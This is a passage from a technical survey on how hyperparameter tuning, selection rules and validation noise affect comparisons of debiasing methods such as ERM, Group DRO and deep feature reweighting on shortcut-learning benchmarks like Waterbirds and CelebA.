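The best configurations varied least in learning rate. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all five of the best configurations for group reweighting and for Group DRO used a rate of 0.00001. ERM and group subsampling mostly did best with higher rates, often 0.0001. Group reweighting also did best with strong weight decay and early stopping. Its best Waterbirds run stopped after three epochs, compared with 257 for ERM.

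On Waterbirds, the winning configurations for group reweighting and Group DRO used the lowest learning rate that Idrissi and colleagues allowed, 0.00001, and the strongest weight decay. Wider search ranges might have improved these two methods and widened their lead over ERM, whose winning learning rate and weight decay were not at the limits of the ranges.

### A fairness benchmark with 100 to 200 searches per method

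Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, gave each method a larger budget of 100 to 200 configurations per dataset. They compared ERM with 13 other methods on Waterbirds and on six datasets with demographic groups, such as gender, age or skin type. They used each method to train a pretrained ResNet-18. The Bayesian search used earlier results to choose the next configuration. It covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, five strengths of weight decay, two optimizers (SGD and Adam) and each method's own settings. The whole benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

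Tan and colleagues conclude that most debiasing methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ERM baseline. The exception is RandAugment, a general technique that applies random changes such as rotations to training images. It improved results for both groups on all seven test sets. FSCL, which pulls together the features of examples that share a class but differ in group, did so on four, and Group DRO did so on one.

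ERM was trained with random horizontal flips as its only augmentation. RandAugment could therefore count as another setting of ERM, and tuning the baseline over augmentation too would have made it even stronger.

Deep feature reweighting beat ERM for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets. The original method fits its last layer to validation data. If Tan and colleagues did the same, its validation scores were computed partly on data it was trained on, which would explain the drop.

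#### Different selection rules for ERM and its rivals

Tan and colleagues used different rules to select the ERM model and the models for the other methods. For ERM, they took the best accuracy that any ERM model reached on each group and chose the model closest to that pair of values, which favors accuracy on both groups. For each other method, they considered the models that beat the chosen ERM model on both groups and took the one with the smallest gap between groups. If none qualified, they looked for models that improved accuracy on the weaker group but reduced it on the stronger one. They could therefore pass over a method's more accurate model for a less accurate one with a smaller gap.

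They also report results for ERM, RandAugment and Group DRO when a single rule, the highest overall validation score, selects the model. The table shows the difference from ERM on the worse-off group, averaged over the seven datasets. The score is accuracy, or the area under the ROC curve for the two skin datasets.

| Selection | RandAugment minus ERM | Group DRO minus ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules, as in the main results | +0.7 points | −0.1 points |
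| Same rule for all | +1.0 points | +0.2 points |

Under the same rule, Group DRO beats ERM on four of the seven datasets instead of two. The mixed rules evidently put the other methods at a slight disadvantage, but the differences are small either way. The other 11 methods in the main comparison were not checked this way.

#### What the significance tests can detect

Tan and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed. They used a Friedman test, which checks for any difference at all, and then a Nemenyi test, which compares pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

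$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ the number of datasets and $q$ a constant that depends on $k$. They left out one method, OxonFair, because it cannot handle datasets with more than two classes. With the remaining 13 methods, seven datasets and the usual 5% level, $q$ is about 3.31 and the critical difference is 6.9. A method that always came third would not differ significantly from one that always came ninth. A lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

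#### Waterbirds with groups defined by background alone

In this benchmark, "worst" means the worse of two groups defined by the sensitive attribute alone. On Waterbirds, one group is all the birds on land and the other is all the birds on water. Each group contains both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, which largely hides the shortcut.

Equalized odds, another of the benchmark's measures, does reveal it by comparing accuracy on the two backgrounds within each class. The last column below converts this measure to the average difference in points.

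| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worse background | Average difference between backgrounds within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.6% | 84.2% | 33.5 |
| RandAugment | 86.1% | 84.5% | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 84.5% | 32.7 |
| Resampling | 87.4% | 84.9% | 9.1 |
| FSCL | 86.8% | 86.3% | 10.0 |
| OxonFair | 90.3% | 89.5% | 5.0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.8% | 89.1% | 2.2 |

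ERM looks competitive in the second column but not in the third. Its usual worst-group accuracy can be bounded from these figures. Let $x$ be the number of points that landbirds lose when the background is water instead of land, and $y$ the number that waterbirds lose when it is land instead of water. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images, and ERM's overall accuracy differs by 2.9 points between the two backgrounds. If each class does better on its usual background, then

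$$x + y = 2 \times 33.5 = 67, \qquad |0.778\,x - 0.222\,y| \le 2.9$$

So $y$ is between 49 and 55 points, and the tuned ERM network recognizes at most about 51% of waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% when they selected ERM by accuracy on class-and-background groups. Trying a hundred or more configurations did not fix the shortcut, at least partly because the selection rule did not favor configurations that relied on it less.

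The comparison may overstate ERM's deficit for two reasons. Several methods in the table use group labels to adjust their training or predictions, which ERM does not. The search also left out settings that matter on this dataset, including batch size. Tan and colleagues advise spending little of the tuning budget on batch size and used 256 throughout, but in their side experiment, reducing it to 128 raised ERM's accuracy on the worse background from 84.2% to 87.0%. That would put ERM ahead of every method in the main comparison except deep feature reweighting and OxonFair, unless other methods also gained from smaller batches. The average difference within classes would still be 24 points.

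### A medical benchmark with reversed correlations

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found much larger gains over ERM. They used three datasets and arranged the training data so that the shortcut agreed with the class on 95% of images:

- In Morpho-MNIST, the task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut is the thickness of the writing.
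- In CheXpert, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut is the patient's sex.
- In a set of retinal scans, the task is to detect deposits called drusen, and the shortcut is an artificial image filter.

Most of the methods divide the network's internal representation into one part for the class and one for the shortcut, then penalize statistical dependence between the two. They measure that dependence in different ways, such as distance correlation or mutual information. Adversarial training instead penalizes features from which a second classifier can predict the shortcut. Rebalancing repeats images with rare combinations of class and shortcut.

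Müller and Berens tested each model on the original test data, on balanced data and on "inverted" data, in which 95% of images have combinations that were rare in training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, and is 50% for guessing.

| Method | Digits, original | Digits, inverted | X-rays, original | X-rays, inverted | Retina, original | Retina, inverted |
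|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96% | 88% | 79% | 46% | 99% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 98% | 97% | 88% | 84% | 99% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 98% | 96% | 83% | 64% | 99% | 93% |
| Distance correlation | 97% | 92% | 79% | 49% | 99% | 88% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 99% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 97% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 98% | 97% |

On inverted X-rays, ERM did worse than guessing. Rebalancing alone gained 38 points, and the best methods gained only one more. On inverted retinal scans, adding the distance-correlation penalty to rebalancing gained another 8 points, though the result for rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points across the five training folds. These results are consistent with the conclusion of Idrissi's team that simple balancing achieves most of what more elaborate methods do.

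The gains depended on the strength of the shortcut. On the digits, no method improved much on ERM until the shortcut agreed with the class on more than 85% of training images. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

However, the ERM baseline was weaker here than in the other benchmarks. Müller and Berens chose the saved version of each model by its loss on held-out training data, where the shortcut still worked. On the two medical datasets, they trained the networks from scratch with a single learning rate (0.001) and a single weight decay strength. Unlike ordinary ERM, their version also had to predict the shortcut from a separate part of its representation, which directly trained its shared layers to encode the shortcut. Training length also varied greatly. On the X-rays, ERM converged in 9 epochs and the mutual-information method in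 132.

### Why the two benchmarks of 2026 differ

The type of data explains much of the disagreement. In the medical benchmark, the shortcut predicts the class on 95% of training images. Most of Tan's datasets contain demographic groups without such a built-in correlation, so unequal accuracy can have other causes, such as poor images of one group. Removing a shortcut cannot fix these other causes. Tan and colleagues note that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but that this was harder on the demographic datasets.

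A method's measured benefit also depends on the share of bias-conflicting images in the test data. Suppose a method raises accuracy on bias-conflicting images by 40 points and lowers it on bias-aligned images by 3. Overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points if 5% of the test images are bias-conflicting, rises by 18.5 points if half are, and rises by 37.9 points if 95% are. The inverted test set, with 95%, shows the largest gain, but a hospital would see that gain only if the correlation reversed in its own data.

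Tuning probably explains part of the difference too. Tan's team searched widely and used group labels to select ERM models, while Müller and Berens tried few settings and used a selection rule that could not detect the shortcut. Nobody has run the medical comparison with a group-aware search for ERM, so how much tuning explains is unknown. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because on Waterbirds, the dataset in Tan's benchmark most like the medical ones, deep feature reweighting cut the gap between backgrounds from 33.5 points to 2.2 even though ERM had a full search.

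### Different winners on different datasets

SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard* (2023), extends the common protocol to 22 methods and many datasets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the ranking of the methods often changes from one SubpopBench dataset to another. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, are negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

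Bell and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the shortcut contributes to each dataset's difficulty. To measure it, they train one model with ERM and one with inverse-group-size weights, then compare how well each explains the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

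Penalizing use of the shortcut helps a lot when $K$ is high and does not help when $K$ is near or below zero.

| Dataset | $K$ | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | Deep feature reweighting | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | Group DRO | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | Group DRO | 75.6% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss | 37.8% |

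On NICO++, reweighting makes the worst group's labels less likely, so the shortcut is apparently not the main difficulty there. Bell and colleagues found that, for several datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, method rankings agreed better with rankings from datasets of similar $K$. They advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own data and trust the benchmark with the closest value. A method can still help when $K$ is low. MultiNLI's $K$ is slightly negative, but Group DRO beat ERM on it by 10 points in the search by Idrissi's team.

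Tuning could also produce disagreement, because an unlucky search can move a method several places in a ranking. Bell and colleagues' work shows signs of this. Deep feature reweighting ranks first on Waterbirds in their analysis of the published SubpopBench scores, but LISA ranks first in their own table of results. However, random tuning errors would pull the correlation between rankings on two datasets toward zero, and would not systematically make it negative. With 22 methods, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.2, so a slightly negative value could still be due to chance. Bell and colleagues report that $K$ hardly changes with hyperparameter tuning, which supports their explanation based on the datasets. Repeating the whole search on both Waterbirds and NICO++ would show how much of the reversal is stable.

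### Whether a tuned baseline is enough

The case for tuned ERM is strongest against methods that do not train on group labels. In the search by Idrissi's team, Just Train Twice gained almost nothing over ERM on average and took nearly twice the computing time per epoch. On the demographic datasets used by Tan's team, few methods of any kind gave consistent improvements, and ordinary augmentation did better than nearly all of them. A practitioner with data like these and limited resources has good reason to work on the learning rate, optimizer and augmentation before trying a specialized method.

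Methods that do train on group labels have done better. Group subsampling and Group DRO beat tuned ERM by an average of 5.3 and 7.0 points in the search by Idrissi and colleagues, and group reweighting beat it by 10.7 points on CivilComments. They ran significance tests only among methods with the same access to group labels, so they did not test these differences.

Some methods can beat ERM by a much larger margin when only a linear classifier is trained. On Waterbirds with fixed CLIP features, Bai and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy for selection in every method, then evaluated each method with ten new random seeds. ERM reached 52.7%, Group DRO 79.8% and LISA 79.7%. Five other methods scored between 47.2% and 52.8%, so a specialized loss alone was not enough for a large gain. Group DRO and LISA use the class and background together, which lets them treat waterbirds on land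 differently from landbirds on land. Several of the other five, such as invariant risk minimization, compare whole environments instead.

Much of this advantage seems to come from the group labels rather than from how sophisticated the method is. Group subsampling needs no new loss function or extra hyperparameter, yet in the search by Idrissi's team it achieved three quarters of Group DRO's average gain over ERM. When MultiNLI is excluded, its average gain is larger than Group DRO's. A new method that trains on group labels should therefore have to beat tuned group balancing as well as tuned ERM.

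## How chance affects tuning, and what repeated searches correct

Most comparisons of debiasing methods use one hyperparameter search per method. A second search could pick another configuration and give a different score, because the result depends on the random seeds, the configurations the search happens to draw, and which images are in the validation and test sets. Repeating the whole search shows how much the score varies for these reasons, but it doesn't help if the validation set is too small to distinguish good configurations from bad ones.

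### Why the best validation score is too high

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land. If a network's true accuracy on such images is $p$ = 80%, its measured accuracy on $n$ = 133 of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{133}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 points.

Suppose a search tries 50 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 80% on this group, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring configuration will score about 87.8%, nearly 8 points too high. The overestimate is 5.3 points for 10 configurations and 9.5 for 200, so a larger tuning budget raises the best validation score even when the search finds no better configuration.

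Real configurations produce less inflation because they all face the same images. A waterbird that every network mistakes for a landbird lowers all the scores equally and has no effect on which one is highest. Only the images on which configurations disagree matter. If any two of the 50 equally accurate configurations disagree on a share $d$ of the images, the best one looks too good by about

$$2.25\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

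Networks with 80% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 32% of images, which gives the 7.8-point inflation described above. If they disagree on only 10%, the inflation falls to 4.4 points.

Real configurations also differ in quality, and a much better one will usually get a higher validation score despite the noise. Selection is less reliable when the difference is small. If one configuration is truly 3 points more accurate than another and they disagree on 10% of images, the worse one still gets the higher validation score about one time in seven.

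The selected model's test score is free of this inflation if the test images weren't used in the selection, but it has noise of its own. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 images in the smallest Waterbirds group across all splits. Removing the 56 training and 133 validation images leaves 642 for testing, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.6 points. ERM and Group DRO also differed by 1.6 points in the search by Idrissi's team, although part of the noise cancels in that comparison because both methods were tested on the same images.

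### Repeating the whole search

A repeated search treats tuning as part of the method and measures the outcome of the whole procedure:

1. Draw fresh random seeds, a fresh set of configurations and, if the data allow it, a fresh split into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a network with every configuration.
3. Select one network by its validation score, using the same selection rule each time.
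4. Record the test score of that network only.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded test scores.

The DomainBed software works this way. Many researchers instead search once and retrain the best configuration with new seeds, or report their best run. The table shows how much compute each approach takes for 50 configurations and five repeats.

| Procedure | Training runs | What the reported spread covers |
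|---|---|---|
| Search once, report the winner | 50 | No spread |
| Search once, retrain the winner five times, report the best run | 55 | No spread, and the score is too high |
| Search once, retrain the winner five times, report the mean | 55 | Seeds, at fixed settings |
| Train every configuration five times, select once | 250 | Seeds, at fixed settings |
| Repeat the search five times | 250 | Seeds, choice of configurations and luck in selection, plus the split if it changes |

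Retraining the winning configuration shows how much the score varies once the settings are known, but not how much it varies with the luck of the search. The spreads that Idrissi's team reported also leave out this second source of variation, even though a new draw of 50 combinations would include ERM's winning one less than half the time. Five separate searches would have taken 250 runs per method and dataset, the same number as their five runs of each configuration. Their design does have the advantage of selecting on the average of five validation scores, which is less noisy than a single score.

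Reporting only the best run favors methods whose results vary more between runs. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On Waterbirds, Idrissi's team found standard deviations of 3.4 points for Group DRO and 1.0 for ERM. Reporting the best of five runs for each would therefore raise Group DRO's expected lead from 1.6 to 4.4 points.

Repeating the search more times also makes the mean test score more precise. If the selected models' test scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the standard error of their mean is 1.5 points with five searches and 0.6 points with 30. A researcher who has enough compute for 250 runs could also divide them into ten searches of 25 configurations. That would give a better estimate of the spread, but the estimate would apply to the method when tuned with a smaller budget.

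### New seeds and new splits

Repeating a search on the official Waterbirds split does not remove the noise that comes from the choice of test images, because every selected network is still tested on the same 642 images of waterbirds on land. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) divides the noise in a test score into two parts. One part is specific to each trained network and averages out over new seeds. The other comes from the choice of test examples, affects every network trained on that split, and can be reduced only by using new splits. If each part accounts for half of the variance, no number of new seeds can bring the standard error on the 642 images below 1.1 points.

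Eve and colleagues therefore recommend repeated cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data at random, trains and tests a model, and averages the scores over $K$ such splits. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a score from one split and $\tau$ the covariance between the scores from two splits. The second term does not go to zero, because different splits reuse the same examples. A common approximation sets $\tau$ to $\sigma^2$ times the share of the data used for testing. With a share of 20%, five splits already bring the variance within a factor of two of its lower limit, so further splits would seem to add little.

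In their experiments, however, further splits often helped a great deal. Eve and colleagues measured the "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. After 20 splits, the gain was about 4 for ridge regression on simulated data and up to about 11 on real data, which consisted of tissue images and Yelp reviews. An approximate formula explains the difference:

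$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

The redundancy $\omega$ is the share of the data used for testing, multiplied by the correlation between two models' losses on the test examples they share. With a test share of 20%, models that always make the same errors have $\omega$ = 0.2, and 20 splits give a gain of 4.2. If the correlation is 0.25, the gain is 10.3. Repeated splits therefore help most when the errors change from one training run to the next, as they tend to with neural networks. Three splits are enough for a first estimate of $\omega$.

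New splits can also change which method appears better. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model BERT had slightly higher mean accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, which usually did better but sometimes failed to learn at all. On a single split, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of runs. BERT scored higher in 56% of runs when accuracy was averaged over 20 splits, compared with 24% for a single split. A debiasing method that occasionally fails to learn could also look better than it is when compared on a single split.

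Eve and colleagues did not study worst-group accuracy, and new splits are less convenient on shortcut benchmarks. A researcher could pool the 831 waterbirds on land, redraw training, validation and test sets of 56, 133 and 642, and do the same for the other groups. This would preserve the group proportions in each set, but the results would not be directly comparable with published scores on the official split. Each new split would also need its own hyperparameter search, or the spread in results would again leave out the effect of tuning.

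### Two validation images per minority group

In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested what happens to tuning when minority examples are extremely scarce. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on small image datasets with a strong shortcut, then applied five correction methods to the same biased networks. Two of these were deep feature reweighting and Group DRO. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's predictions:

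- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction in the network's activations that encodes the shortcut and removes it by projection.
- **RR-ClArC** fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher identifies those in which the true class has stayed the same, and the method adds them to the training data with their original label.

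Four datasets came in two versions each, making eight in all. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the class on 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class had the same 98-to-2 split and the other was split evenly. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance, which was less extreme.

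The table shows their test results averaged over the nine datasets. Methods that need the true group labels have access to them. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies.

| Method | Settings searched | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | None | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Five strengths of weight decay | 71.3% | 48.4% |
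| P-ClArC | Large grid | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Larger grid | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Mostly default settings | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the methods were not compared on equal terms. The CFKD teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. Deep feature reweighting had to refit the network's last layer on images already used to train it. On most datasets it used only 32 images, and the network usually classified nearly all of them correctly before the refitting, which left little to learn from. The result tables give a single score per method and dataset, with no measure of spread.

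For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender selected models by average group accuracy on the validation set. A group of two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that does no better than a coin flip on the minority group gets both images right a quarter of the time. Among 20 independent configurations of this kind, the probability that at least one gets both right is

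$$1 - 0.75^{20} = 99.7\%$$

The symmetric versions have two minority groups, so all four images have to be classified correctly, and the probability is 72%. Having so few images can also eliminate good models. A network with a true accuracy of 90% on a minority group misclassifies at least one of two images 19% of the time.

Several of their results show this kind of luck. On the asymmetric version of a hair-color task, P-ClArC scored best on the validation data when it removed the shortcut direction in the first layer, but best on the test data when it removed it in the sixth. On a smile-recognition task with inferred group labels, the RR-ClArC model with the highest validation score reached only 57.0% on the test data, while the model ranked 12th would have done about as well as the best one chosen with true labels.

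The synthetic "Squares" dataset gives a rough idea of the size of the effect of chance. On its symmetric version, the inferred group labels differed from the true ones on only three of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with the inferred ones. Much of this seven-point difference is probably chance, because slightly less accurate labels should not improve the score.

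A larger search can make matters worse under these conditions, because each additional configuration is another chance for a poor model to get the few minority images right by luck. Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave more consistent results than RR-ClArC partly because they tried so few settings for Group DRO. Repeating the search would reveal the problem as a wide spread of test scores but would not solve it, since every repeat would still select by luck.

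### Tuning on the test set

Researchers sometimes choose hyperparameters directly on the test set, which inflates the reported result in the same way that selection inflates the best validation score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, using eight networks on each of five benchmarks. They ran 30 searches of 30 configurations per network, with new splits, configurations and seeds for each search. This produced 36,000 trained models and took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

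Each search yielded two models from the same 30 candidates, one picked by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, so only the selection data differed. The last two columns of the table show how many of the eight networks changed rank, compared with the ranking when all eight were tuned on validation data.

| Benchmark | Points gained by tuning on the test set | Rank changes, one network tuned on the test set | Rank changes, all tuned on the test set |
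|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

Eighteen of the 40 networks changed rank when each was tuned on the test set while its rivals were tuned on validation data, but only 2 did when all were tuned on the test set. Both changes were between adjacent networks whose scores differed by 0.3 points or less, far below the variation between searches. The best network on each benchmark stayed the same.

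The gains were small partly because the two selection rules often picked the same configuration. Tuning on the test set gained nothing in 41% of the MNIST-1D searches and 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, nearly always for this reason. For 35 of the 40 networks, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between searches. Fregonara and colleagues also estimated that the learning rate accounted for 24% to 32% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and the random seed for 16% to 28%, so the best result in a search is partly due to a lucky seed.

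These results do not carry over to benchmarks where the test data also contain information about the shortcut. Fregonara's team drew validation and test data from the same distribution as the training data, so each trained model had the same true accuracy on both. Tuning on the test set could therefore exploit only sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows.

If the shortcut works in the validation data but fails in the test data, a researcher who tunes on the test set also learns which configurations avoid the shortcut, and learns this more reliably when the test set is larger. The gain can then be far larger than the 2.8 points at the top of the table. It can also differ between methods, so tuning all of them on the test set may change their ranking.

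### When the worst group changes

Worst-group accuracy adds a second selection, because the researcher chooses the best configuration and then reports its lowest group accuracy. Noise affects which group is lowest. The two lowest group accuracies of Liu's ERM model on Waterbirds were only 0.7 points apart, so a slightly different test set could easily have reversed their order.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this problem in prompt optimization, which improves a language model's instructions instead of its weights. One task was CivilComments, with eight groups defined by the identity a comment mentions. They measured each group's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments. When they resampled the test comments, the group that was originally worst stayed the worst in fewer than half of the resamples, compared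 with about nine in ten on two other benchmarks.

They also calculated how large a gain chance alone would produce. In each of 4,000 resamples, they computed every prompt's gain over the starting prompt, subtracted the gain observed on the full test set so that only noise remained, and kept the highest result. With 36 prompts, these highest results averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had gained 1.9 points, less than expected from chance alone.

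Researchers could use the same calculation to check a hyperparameter search. It needs only each configuration's saved predictions, although resampling the test examples does not account for noise from random seeds. The calculation also shows how much testing on the same examples reduces inflation. With 400 comments per group and an accuracy of 66.5%, 36 prompts with independent errors would have produced an apparent gain of up to about 5 points, nearly twice the 2.7 that Marchenko and Somov found.

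Worst-group accuracy is noisier than an average because it is a minimum over groups. On all three benchmarks, chance alone raised worst-group accuracy about three times as much as balanced accuracy over the whole test set. On CivilComments, only 60% of the differences in worst-group accuracy that were clear on one half of the test data held on the other half, compared with 89% for the mean over groups. Dividing the test set into finer groups adds more noise. On MultiNLI, 17 of 22 optimized prompts had a significant gain when Marchenko and Somov treated the test set as one group, but none did when they divided the same examples into ten random groups.

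Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In a task with comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points because German then had the lowest score. Reporting the change for the originally worst group as well would show such cases.

### Selection scores for small validation sets

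If worst-group accuracy is too noisy, a researcher can tune on a more stable score. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) advise tuning on the metric that matters when validation data are plentiful and on overall loss when they are scarce. They tested this on simulated regression problems where the settings that minimized overall loss did not minimize worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning on worst-group loss reduced that loss. With 260 points, tuning on worst-group loss became unreliable, and it gave one randomized method a higher worst-group loss than tuning on overall loss did.

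The advice is risky for shortcut learning because overall loss on skewed data favors models that rely on the shortcut. The discussion of selection rules used two invented Waterbirds configurations, which scored 45% and 88% on waterbirds on land. Selecting by average accuracy on skewed validation data favors the first, and more data makes that choice more consistent. If a researcher instead compared the two on only two images of waterbirds on land and broke ties with a coin flip, they would choose the first only about 19% of the time, assuming independent errors. Overall loss is more useful for choosing among configurations that rely on the shortcut to a similar extent, where the differences are too small to detect with a few minority images.

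Average group accuracy is a compromise that still penalizes reliance on the shortcut, because it gives every group equal weight, but uses all the validation images. If all four groups in the Waterbirds validation set have an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of their average is 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for one of the small groups alone. However, a large improvement in one group can hide a decline in another. On the symmetric hair-color task of Delzer and Bender, deep feature reweighting raised average group accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4.

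Mussard and colleagues propose a score between the two, "Top-M worst group accuracy", which is based on the $M$ worst groups instead of only one. If the score is the mean over three equally large groups with independent errors, its standard error is that of a single group divided by $\sqrt{3}$, so 3.5 points would become 2.0. They designed the score for data with many groups, and report that it led to better final worst-group accuracy on such data. Each of their datasets has 400 groups, one for each combination of 20 classes and 20 visual styles. Waterbirds has only four groups, so a score based on the worst three would be close to average group accuracy.

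Marchenko and Somov are more skeptical of such scores. They tried the mean over the worst quarter of groups and found that it replicated better than the minimum, but mainly because it ranked prompts almost the same way as the overall mean. A smoother score may therefore be more stable because it gives less weight to the worst group.

Cross-validation also reduces the noise, because it uses every minority example for validation once. In the study by Delzer and Bender, each minority group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Five-fold cross-validation would train five networks per configuration, each on eight of these images, and validate each network on the remaining two. A configuration that does no better than a coin flip would then have to get all ten images right by luck to score perfectly. The chance of that is about 0.1% for one such configuration and 2% for at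 least one of 20, compared with 99.7% for at least one of 20 when there are only two validation images. Cross-validation would require five times as many training runs.

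## What papers report about tuning, and what they should report

Readers can separate a method's effect from the effect of its tuning only if authors describe how they tuned every method they compare. A 2022 audit and four recent papers suggest that authors often omit part of this description, and that these omissions can change which method appears best.

### An audit from 2022

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, examined four earlier debiasing papers. Three did not report how the hyperparameters or the saved version of each network were chosen. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, which requires labels for the shortcut. The setups also differed, with two papers using convolutional networks on Colored MNIST and two using a fully connected one. Shrestha and colleagues had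 already criticized mismatched architectures and tuning on test data in 2021. Four papers are too few to show how common these problems were in the field.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues proposed a selection rule called the Align-Conflict (AC) score. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on bias-aligned validation images, $a$, and the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, $c$:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

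The harmonic mean of the aligned and conflicting accuracies is closer to the lower one, so a network can't get a high AC score by doing well only on bias-aligned images. In the invented Waterbirds example from the discussion of selection rules, with the groups in their training proportions, configuration A relies on the background and gets 98.9% of the aligned images and 68.0% of the conflicting ones right, for an AC score of 80.6%. Configuration B gets 94.8% and 89.5%, for a score of 92.1%, so the AC score selects B.

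Lee and colleagues tuned nine methods, including ERM, under both rules. On Waterbirds with 5% bias-conflicting images, AC selection raised the methods' mean accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from 42.8% to 61.1%. On Colored MNIST with the same percentage, it raised the mean by only 0.2 points. They report only averages over the nine methods for this comparison, so readers can't tell whether the methods' ranking changed.

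The ranking changed with the strength of the shortcut. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, the best debiasing method reached 66.7% accuracy and ERM reached 34.6%. With 20%, ERM had the highest accuracy of the nine methods (92.8%). The four audited papers used training sets with at most 5% bias-conflicting images, where debiasing can improve accuracy the most.

The AC score also has a weakness, because it pools all bias-conflicting images and can hide low accuracy in a small group. On Waterbirds, most of these images are landbirds on water. A configuration with 98% accuracy on the aligned images, 98% on landbirds on water and only 60% on waterbirds on land would score 93.4%. It would rank above B, even though B's worst-group accuracy is 88%.

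A network that ignores the image can also score well. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" is right on about 77% of both aligned and conflicting images in the Waterbirds training data, so its AC score is about 77%, although its worst-group accuracy is zero. This may have happened in the audit with a method called SoftCon, which ranked first on Waterbirds at the four strongest shortcut settings. Its test accuracy was between 77.7% and 78.0% each time, and its accuracy on bias-conflicting images was nearly the same. Accuracy for each class would show whether SoftCon was predicting "landbird" for almost every image, but the results do not include it.

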